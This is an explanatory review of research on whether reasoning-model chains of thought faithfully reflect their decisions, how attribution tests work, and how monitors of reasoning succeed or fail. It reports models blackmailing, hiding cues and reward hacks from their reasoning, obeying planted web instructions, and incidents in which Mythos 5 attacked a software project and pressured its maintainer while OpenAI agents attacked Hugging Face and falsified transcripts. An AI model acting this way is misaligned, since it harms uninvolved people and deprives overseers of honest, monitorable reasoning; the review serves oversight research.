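Compression is a good explanation for leaving out small influences, but a weaker one when the omitted factor changed the answer, as in the cue test. The blackmail responses also included sentences about survival that made almost no difference, which a summary short of space should drop first. Something besides length must affect what goes into the text, such as what the model has learned in training to treat as a respectable reason.

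Zaman and Srivastava's own evidence for compression comes from sampling each question 128 times and calculating the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the cue. With the professor's opinion, this reached about 90% at 16 responses for one small model, and stayed below 50% for two others. If every response has the same chance $m$ of mentioning the cue, the figure is

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

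If each response independently has a 13% chance ($m$) of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses ($k$) mentions it is 89%. A figure near 90% is therefore compatible with each response leaving out the cue 87% of the time, and a user normally sees only one response. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with $k$ points to incomplete reporting rather than occasional honesty. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as $k$ grows, whatever the reason responses omit the cue, so the rise doesn't favour either explanation.

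They also argue that the curves differ by cue, since the figure hardly rose for the smaller models when the cue was metadata or black squares. That shows that models report some kinds of influence more readily than others, but not what happened in the responses that didn't mention the cue.

### Erasing a stated fact from the model

More of the evidence comes from tests of whether the stated steps affect the answer at all. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. Another erases a stated fact from the model itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) developed the second test in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* because deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. A model that has learned that copper conducts heat can still use this fact after the sentence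 is removed.

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a chain of thought, and the researchers keep the question only if the answers agree.
2. They split the reasoning into sentences and choose one.
3. They adjust some of the model's parameters so that the content words of that sentence become less likely. They also train it to keep its behaviour on sentences from other questions.
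4. They ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning.

They repeat this for every sentence, starting from the original model each time. If erasing at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful.

They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on four sets of questions. The erasure changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed answers more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. The models otherwise remained intact, with MMLU scores never falling by more than 0.3 percentage points. When the models then wrote new reasoning, it supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases that a language model judged, so the erasure had changed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

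Tutek and colleagues treat these percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an answer may stay the same even when the reasoning is faithful. The erasure may have failed, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer. The bound holds only if the changes in the answer are due to the erased fact, but each erasure also changed about 1% to 5% of answers to other questions in the same set. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, accidental changes at that rate could affect roughly 20% of answers when each response has about five sentences, while the test counted 31% as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, the figures are 15% and 71%, so most of those changes are probably due to the erased fact.

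People reading the reasoning would not have picked out the steps whose erasure most affected the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well individual steps supported the answer in 100 cases. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose erasure made the original answer more likely.

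Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning test to responses that had failed the cue test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the responses they could test contained a step that changed the answer when erased. They take this as a sign that the cue test is too harsh, but the two results don't conflict, because they concern different influences on the answer. A model can rely on the fact that copper conducts heat, say so, and still choose its answer partly because of a professor it never mentions. The unlearning test can confirm the first influence but can't reveal the second, because it only erases what the text already contains.

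## When does attribution give a wrong or empty explanation?

Nearly every attribution method measures or estimates how the answer changes when part of the text changes. An analyst can do this correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose the bank's prompt contains two bad signs, the missed payments and a "high risk" flag from a credit agency. The model declines 30% of the time if the prompt contains neither, and 90% if it contains one or both. Deleting either sign alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. An analyst who removes one item at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both cuts the decline rate by 60 percentage points.

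Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time makes it look as if neither was a cause. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Something similar happens when an analyst deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning and the model makes the same point a few lines later.

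Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double zero. They add the cues in every possible order and average what each one contributes. If the missed payments come first, they raise refusals from 30% to 90% and the flag adds nothing. If the flag comes first, the missed payments add nothing. Their Shapley value is therefore (60 + 0) / 2 = 30 points, and so is the flag's. But the same values can arise in very different situations:

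| How the two cues combine | Refusals with neither | With one | With both | Drop when one of the two is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Their effects add up | 30% | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 30 points |
| They work only together | 30% | 30% | 90% | 60 points | 30 points |

An applicant would need to know which row applies, because in the top row both the flag and the missed payments must be removed, while in the bottom row removing either one is enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two models that always give identical responses. Each gets half the credit, even though removing just one of them would lose nothing.

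Researchers disagree about how to divide credit among copies of the same content. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds that identical contributors should get equal credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how far credit spreads across duplicate passages and treats less spreading as better. The right choice depends on the purpose, because a reader who wants a passage to check needs only one copy, while a developer who wants to remove the cause needs all of them.

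An attribution score of zero is also easy to misread. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes a rule that credits the model's training if removing passages one at a time never makes the response less likely. Under that rule, a fact that appears twice in the prompt could wrongly count as something the model already knew, because removing one copy leaves the other.

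In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies cause this problem in long documents, where a number from a chart may reappear in the text or the summary. In about a fifth of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place that the benchmark marks as its source. For each model, the researchers took the questions with such copies that it had answered correctly and hid the marked source. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of them correctly, but only 53% when the researchers hid every copy they had found. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 86% and 31%. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was hidden but became wrong when all the known copies were hidden. These percentages are rough, because there were only 25 to 32 questions per model.

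The best remedy is to remove suspected causes together and also to add each one alone. In the bank's case, removing both cues shows that at least one mattered, and adding each cue alone to a prompt that has neither shows that either is enough. Mueller also recommends both adding and removing causes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten cues have 1,024 combinations. He therefore suggests a search that builds up sets of causes step by step.

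When a document repeats a fact, software can look for the restatements and hide them all. Yuan and colleagues found that this achieved 78% of the extra effect of hiding every copy they had marked. Hiding every match for the key words or figures worked at least as well, but it covered three times as much of the document, so it could easily remove other information that mattered. Neither method can show which copy the model used.

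### Links that don't form a chain

Methods that trace an answer back through the reasoning assume that if one step influences a second, and the second influences the answer, then the first influences the answer too. Mueller gives a standard counterexample. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

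Attribution through a chain of thought can credit an input that did not change the answer. Suppose an email contains a malicious instruction, and the model writes that it should ignore the instruction and then answers the user's question correctly. The model's decision to ignore the instruction depends on the instruction being there, and the correct answer may depend on that decision. FlashTrace or CAGE could then trace credit from the answer back to the malicious instruction, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. To check whether the instruction changed the answer, the analyst has to delete it and let the model reason again from the start.

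### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit to the reasoning on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text there, and off-policy if not. They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. At the five most important points in each response, they inserted sentences that questioned the plan, for example by expressing doubt. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other responses. To get the on-policy sentences, they resampled the model at the same point until it wrote something with the intended meaning.

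They then looked at the text just before and after each insertion. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last column comes from a separate experiment with math problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed plan |
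|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Other models | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other responses | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

Final outcomes differed much more than you would expect from these local effects, since only the resampled sentences greatly reduced blackmail or whistleblowing. A change of plan can evidently be minor or short-lived. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" only switched the model from exploiting the executive's passcode to exploiting his affair.

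A language model's only input is the text, so the same words would have the same effect whoever wrote them, and the difference must come from the wording. After the model speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode, the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which responds to that specific thought. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, and in one example the model continued as if it weren't there. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of naturalness. The resampled sentences may have made more definite objections, and matching sentences by overall meaning wouldn't rule that out.

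The result matters for older tests that edit the reasoning by hand or with another model, such as those that insert mistakes. If the model ignores an edit because it doesn't fit, the test will wrongly suggest that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a lack of effect is weak evidence. An edit that changes the answer in the way its meaning implies is still good evidence, whoever wrote it. The problem may be smaller in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

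Resampling is the better method, but it works only if the model sometimes writes the kind of sentence the researchers want to test. If the model never does, they have to insert one. They should also try inserting a harmless sentence in the same style to see how much the interruption itself changes the result.

### Important compared with what?

Suppose the bank's model declines an application 90% of the time when the applicant earns £30,000. It declines 85% of the time if the prompt leaves out the income, 20% if the income is £60,000, and 97% if it is £15,000. The £30,000 income therefore raised the chance of being declined by 5 points, raised it by 70, or lowered it by 7, depending on which of these three alternatives it is compared with.

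All three figures are correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know why a richer neighbour got a loan needs the comparison with £60,000, while an auditor who asks what the model does without income data needs the comparison in which income is missing. Explaining reasoning steps involves the same choice of comparison. A sentence may look important compared with one that makes a different point, but not compared with what the model would usually have written there.

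Some attribution methods compare the prompt with a baseline that is hard to interpret. In the version of integrated gradients that Pan and colleagues describe, the baseline sets the numbers representing each token to zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual prompt.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that scores of this kind can be useless for predicting what a model would do. Their result applies to methods with two properties:

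- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, meaning roughly that its behaviour near the input can vary independently of its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing.

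For example, suppose a model considers only income, and declines 30% of applicants at a baseline of £50,000 and 90% at £30,000. Completeness fixes the score for income at 60 points, however the model behaves at other incomes. Refusals could fall steadily as income rises, or they could increase to 95% at £32,000 and fall only above £45,000. The score is the same in both cases, so an applicant earning £30,000 can't use it to work out whether earning £2,000 more would help. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up the effects of many inputs.

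The theorem shows only what can happen with some models. It also doesn't cover methods whose scores needn't add up in this way, such as deleting one passage at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the applicant, that means entering £32,000 each time and counting the refusals.

When two inputs are correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, retraining can produce models that are about equally good but rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when this happens, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model correctly, stay the same after retraining, and place every input above or below every other. The result doesn't rule out explaining one fixed model. But if the bank retrains its model, last year's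 explanation may no longer hold, even if the decisions look much the same.

### Tests that resemble the method

Deletion scores such as RISE and MAS check a ranking by deleting the highest-ranked text. Some attribution methods produce their rankings in nearly the same way, which gives them an advantage on these tests. Suppose deleting a heading disrupts the model's output for reasons unrelated to the heading's meaning. The method will rank the heading highly, and the test will confirm the ranking, because both measure the same disruption.

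The deletion scores that Pan and colleagues use can have this problem. Computing them involves replacing the deleted tokens with a filler such as padding, so the scores partly measure how the model responds to damaged text. The model might never generate its original reasoning from such a prompt.

Their own results show that deletion scores can favour the wrong method. In a retrieval task with four questions at once, a method that masks text piece by piece beat AttnLRP on two deletion scores, RISE (0.239 against 0.263) and MAS (0.327 against 0.451), where lower is better. But it recovered only 9% of the planted tokens, while AttnLRP recovered 20%. The same thing happened in a task where one question had four answers. These are only two of eleven tasks, so deletion scores still have some value, but a small lead on them is weak evidence that a method is better.

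Replacing text with plausible alternatives doesn't guarantee a better attribution than masking it. REAGENT, one of the methods that Pan and colleagues tested, replaces words with ones from a second language model, but it recovered fewer planted tokens than plain masking in ten of the eleven tasks.

A better way to test an attribution method is to plant a known cause in the model's input, as in the tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace, because the correct attribution then doesn't depend on how the method works. Researchers should also rerun the model without the planted text to confirm that the text changed the model's answer. They should plant subtle causes too, since a method that finds a blatant instruction may still miss the influence of a name on a résumé.

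Tests with known answers can also go wrong if they accept only one location as correct. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems that cite passages to support their answers, giving credit for copies of the right passage. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20th place to 4th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th. Some benchmarks identify the right passage by masking candidates and checking whether the answer gets worse. Masking one copy often doesn't make the answer worse, so these benchmarks include too few questions that have copies. They leave out many of the cases where deletion methods do worst.

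### What a token meant to the model

A high attribution score shows that a token mattered, but not what it represented in the model. Levy and colleagues argue that people should treat reasoning tokens as stored state, which the model uses to continue its work, rather than as a description of that work.

Attribution can give a wrong or empty explanation when we assume that the text includes every step. For example, a program could calculate two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second, and its output wouldn't show the missing step. Even if attribution correctly found that every written number mattered, a reader still wouldn't know how the program calculated them, because different calculations can produce the same text.

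The other mistake is to assume that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds 10 to every number it writes. Each number matters, but none means what it seems to. They suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could also be a code for something else. They also cite studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers, so useful text doesn't have to make sense to a reader.

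Levy and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Models learn from huge amounts of ordinary language, so they may tend to use words in their ordinary sense. Using a private code would go against that training and might take extra computation.

Experiments mostly support the objection. In the lookup chains that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited, for example, Qwen3-4B usually gave the answer that the new name implied. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the résumé experiment, where "But his skills are relevant" slightly raised the chance of an interview for three candidates.

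The same experiment has exceptions. "So maybe yes" lowered the chance of an interview by 1.1 percentage points for one résumé, and "That seems relevant" lowered it by 1.6 points for another. These effects are small and could be noise. They can also be explained without a private code, because each effect is relative to what the model would otherwise have written. If the model was already likely to recommend an interview, a hesitant "maybe" could be less favourable than the usual next sentence.

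We can therefore reasonably start by assuming that the model uses a step much as a reader would, but attribution scores can't confirm this. A better check uses two tests. The first changes the step's meaning, with the new answer predicted in advance. The second rewords the original step without changing its meaning, to see whether the answer stays the same. If the answer changes as predicted in the first test and stays the same in the second, the assumption is probably right. If changing the meaning has no effect, the model may be using the step differently, or another part of the text may make the same point.

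### What an attribution claim should report

Anyone who claims that part of a text influenced a model's answer should state:

- which part they scored, and whether they explained one token, a sentence or the whole answer
- whether they measured a direct or a total effect, and whether the model wrote new reasoning after the change
- what they compared the original text with, and why that comparison suits the question
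- who or what wrote any replacement text, and whether the model would plausibly have written it
- whether they looked for copies and other sufficient causes, and tested them both together and alone
- how large the effect was, over how many runs, and how much an irrelevant edit changed the answer
- how they checked the method's accuracy, including at least one test with a known cause
- whether they claim only that the text mattered or also that they know what it meant to the model, and what evidence they have for its meaning.

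## What does attribution add to the monitoring of reasoning models?

A bank that handles thousands of loan applications can't run careful attribution tests on every decision, but it can have a monitor read all the reasoning and flag the decisions that need a closer look. Staff can then use attribution to examine those decisions and to find out what the monitor misses.

### What a monitor of reasoning does

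*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The first is that models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues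 consider this tendency less reliable because a model could lose it, for example if training penalized long reasoning.

The text is also usually easy to understand. Models that exploited flaws in their scoring have written "Let's hack", and one that obeyed an instruction planted on a website wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on the website. Even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily try again.

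Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Nobody knows whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Plans that a model must work out in advance and keep secret probably do, but a model with a lot of responsibility could do damage through an action that takes little thought. If a task doesn't require written reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

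### One question instead of a full account

A monitor needs only enough evidence to answer the question it is checking, not a complete account of how the model reached its answer. If the bank's model writes "Eastfield is a risky area, so I should be strict", that is enough for a monitor looking for bias by district, even if the text misdescribes how the model weighed the income. A text that describes the income and missed payments accurately but leaves out Eastfield is mostly faithful but useless to this monitor.

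Meek, Sprejer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that the cue test provides no information when a model keeps its original answer. They therefore also measure verbosity, which is whether the chain of thought lists every factor needed to solve the task, and combine it with faithfulness in a single monitorability score. They found that models could appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they left out key factors, and that scores differed sharply between model families. However, the factors *needed* for a loan decision would not include the district, so a model could score well on verbosity and still hide the influence that worries the auditor.

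*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a more formal condition. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the reasoning and $O$ for the output, monitoring the reasoning can help only if

$$I(Z; O \mid X) > 0$$

Monitoring a model's reasoning can help only if someone who already has the prompt can predict the output better by also reading the reasoning. This condition isn't sufficient, because the extra information may be irrelevant to what the monitor is looking for, or the monitor may not be capable enough to use it.

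The paper also assumes that the property of interest depends only on the prompt and the output. This works for questions such as whether a program cheats on its tests, which an expert could answer by reading the program. But two runs can have the same loan application and the same refusal with different causes, so an expert couldn't tell from these alone whether the district changed the decision. Testing a monitor on questions about causes requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

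### How OpenAI tests monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's environment and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
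- Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program games its scoring. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

An intervention evaluation is a form of attribution. Researchers change an input, measure its total effect on behaviour, and check whether the monitor could have identified that influence from the text. Suppose the bank's model refuses 90 of 100 applications that mention Eastfield and 70 of 100 otherwise identical applications that don't. Leaving chance aside, the district must have changed at least 20 decisions. The monitor reads the reasoning from both sets and blames the district for 12 refusals in the first set and 2 in the second. It has caught at most 12 of the 20 or more affected decisions, and its 2 flags in the second set must be false alarms. Without the intervention,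 the researchers could not tell whether 12 flags were too many or too few.

OpenAI's charts combine the two kinds of error in a score called G-mean², which is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the other cases.

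In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task that tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible. This low monitorability is consistent with the cue experiments.

OpenAI also trained a family of models using amounts of computing power that varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it used more computation and was slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

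Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, also helped. The questions helped most when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor had only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it.

These results are a year old, and newer ones are less encouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, reasoning monitoring is substantially less effective for OpenAI's Astra than it was for its Sol model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring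 is "progressively diminishing".

Overseers may not always need the reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and finds disagreement about whether watching what models do, and blocking or reversing suspicious actions, could be enough. OpenAI's results suggest that this would catch less than monitoring that also reads the reasoning.

### Finding causes that the text leaves out

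In experiments, researchers have used attribution to find influences that a monitor would miss, such as the name on a résumé or the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of how necessary the reasoning is. They tested three of these levels and found monitoring failures at each.

A bank could use the same approach to check its monitor, by changing only the district in a sample of past applications. If the change had a large effect but the monitor raised few flags, the bank couldn't trust the monitor on this question. However, the bank would first have to suspect that the district matters.

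Attribution can also show a monitor where to look, as AttnTrace did for the detector DataSentinel. The task there was to detect malicious instructions in a document, which is easier than finding a subtle bias in a model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also propose comparing the words a monitor flags as important with those identified by methods that examine the model's internals. This is still only a proposal, and a disagreement could be hard to interpret. If a model writes that it could lie to a customer and then doesn't, the sentence may have no influence on the answer, but the developer would still want to know about it. A low attribution score is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a monitor's warning.

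### Testing the reasoning behind a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Schulz (2025) outlines one that relies on monitoring the chain of thought. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, then shows that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities that the reasoning makes possible.

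The first step is in effect an attribution test on the whole chain of thought. If a model completes a dangerous task in 40% of runs with reasoning and 1% without it, the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the successes. That doesn't establish the second step, because text that is essential to the task could still leave out what the monitor is meant to detect, as in the thyroid experiment. The developer therefore has to test detection separately, preferably with the same tasks and the same monitor that will be in use.

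Finer tests could show whether the specific reasoning a monitor reads has any effect. Korbak and colleagues suggest tests like those of Lanham and colleagues, which alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the result is inconclusive because the model may have ignored or corrected the edit. Frequent changes would show that the text matters, but a safety case would also need evidence that the text reveals the model's intentions.

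Using these tests to support a full safety case remains a proposal. Schulz's paper is a roadmap and research agenda, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much monitorability would be enough in a given setting. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators look bad, the earliest bad one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Developers can choose how to measure each condition, so they can adopt better methods as these appear, but two companies' figures could be hard to compare.

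### Investigating an incident afterwards

Investigators have already used reruns to study a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people uninvolved in the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

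The model had reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, ran the model in simulated copies of the evaluation and also asked it directly about the situation. It often concluded again that the people were simulated, with invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

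These findings count against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed nobody real would be affected. They don't rule it out, because a model may reach one conclusion during a long task and another when asked directly. A more specific test, like the one Macar and colleagues ran on the blackmail scenario, is to remove the claim about a simulation each time it appears and see whether the model attacks less often.

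Investigators of a larger incident that month had to rely much more on reading. OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate during another cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning. Because there was so much text, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

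METR concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had completed their tasks in the intended way. An attribution experiment could test this explanation by putting the same model in the same situation, telling it truthfully that no such check exists, and counting how often it still joins the attack. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

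METR had asked for more than this. It wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. This would trace the behaviour to its origins in training, which scoring the prompt and the reasoning can't do. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the incident, but EU rules don't require an independent external investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

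AISI has shown that investigators can rerun a model to test explanations of a real incident. Tracing a real attack back through the reasoning to the sentences or messages that caused it is still a proposal.

### Who can run the tests

Access determines which of these tests are possible:

| | Change the prompt and rerun | Read the original reasoning | Resample from a reasoning step | Trace influence inside the model |
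|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a company that shows only summaries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Researcher with an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer, while the model is available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR, for the main model in the Hugging Face incident | No | Yes | No | No |

A bank that sees only summaries of the model's reasoning could still test for bias by district without its supplier's help, but it could not find out which reasoning steps carried the district's influence. Tracing requires the model's weights, and resampling requires the original reasoning text for the model to continue from.

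For those who have access, the obstacle is computation. Resampling 100 times from each of five suspicious steps takes 500 runs. An agent's run can last much longer than a run on a mathematics problem, and a fair rerun also has to restore the files, websites and messages the agent had at that point. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents were writing to each other, so changing what one agent did could have changed what hundreds of others read. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, even without reruns of the main model.

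Outsiders may also be unable to publish what they see. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 and had it paraphrase others. Readers of the public report can't fully check METR's interpretation, let alone repeat its analysis.

### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers who train reasoning models usually reward the result, not the reasoning, so the model keeps whatever writing helps it succeed. If they also reward reasoning that looks good, the model learns to write for that purpose too. A model penalized for mentioning a shortcut can improve its score either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues first drew wide attention to this problem in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues cite their work when warning that such training might make the reasoning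 a less faithful record of how models reach decisions.

Google has since published figures on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and describe a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

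If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have found slightly fewer hacks even though the total rose. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. This was one small run, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

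Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same parts of a model usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may affect the reasoning too. People who see the reasoning may also let it influence the ratings that developers use for training. Another cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), is a reward that doesn't match what the developers want. Ordinary training doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor, though. OpenAI found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, although much larger runs might give a different result.

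This problem complicates the case for giving outsiders access. If companies showed the full reasoning to everyone, users could spot and report problems. But Korbak and colleagues worry that companies would train the reasoning to look safe to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment, so they make no recommendation either way. Giving access only to auditors and incident investigators would probably create less of this pressure than publishing everything.

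Intervention tests can reveal the damage because they measure an influence whether or not the text mentions it. A developer could repeat the tests throughout training and watch for influences that stay as strong while the monitor detects them less often. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But the developer should not train the model to pass the tests, since that would put the reasoning under the same kind of pressure again.

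## What can still be explained when a model reasons outside the written text?

Attribution through a chain of thought scores the words a model has written. If the bank's model reads the loan application and immediately answers "Decline", it has written no sentence about the thin margin that could be deleted, replaced or traced back to the missed payments. The model may still have compared the income with the repayments, but only in the computation that produced that one word.

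### Computation between one token and the next

A transformer with 60 layers can put a result through at most 60 stages of processing before it has to write a token. A looped architecture, also called recurrent depth, raises this limit by sending the output of some layers back into the same layers before the model writes anything. If $a$ layers come before the loop, $k$ are inside it and $b$ come after it, and the model goes round $r$ times, each token passes through

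$$\text{depth} = a + rk + b$$

layers. With 20 layers in each part, going round once gives a depth of 60 and going round four times gives 120. The model does twice as much work in sequence without writing an extra word. Each round passes on vectors of several thousand numbers, which a reader can't understand and a sentence-scoring method can't divide into steps.

Reasoning in such vectors is called latent reasoning. Some designs go further than looping and pass vectors instead of words from one token position to the next, so the unwritten chain could become as long as a written one. *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, says that experts disagree about whether latent-reasoning architectures will become dominant. But even without a new architecture, models can do more unwritten reasoning by making better use of their existing layers.

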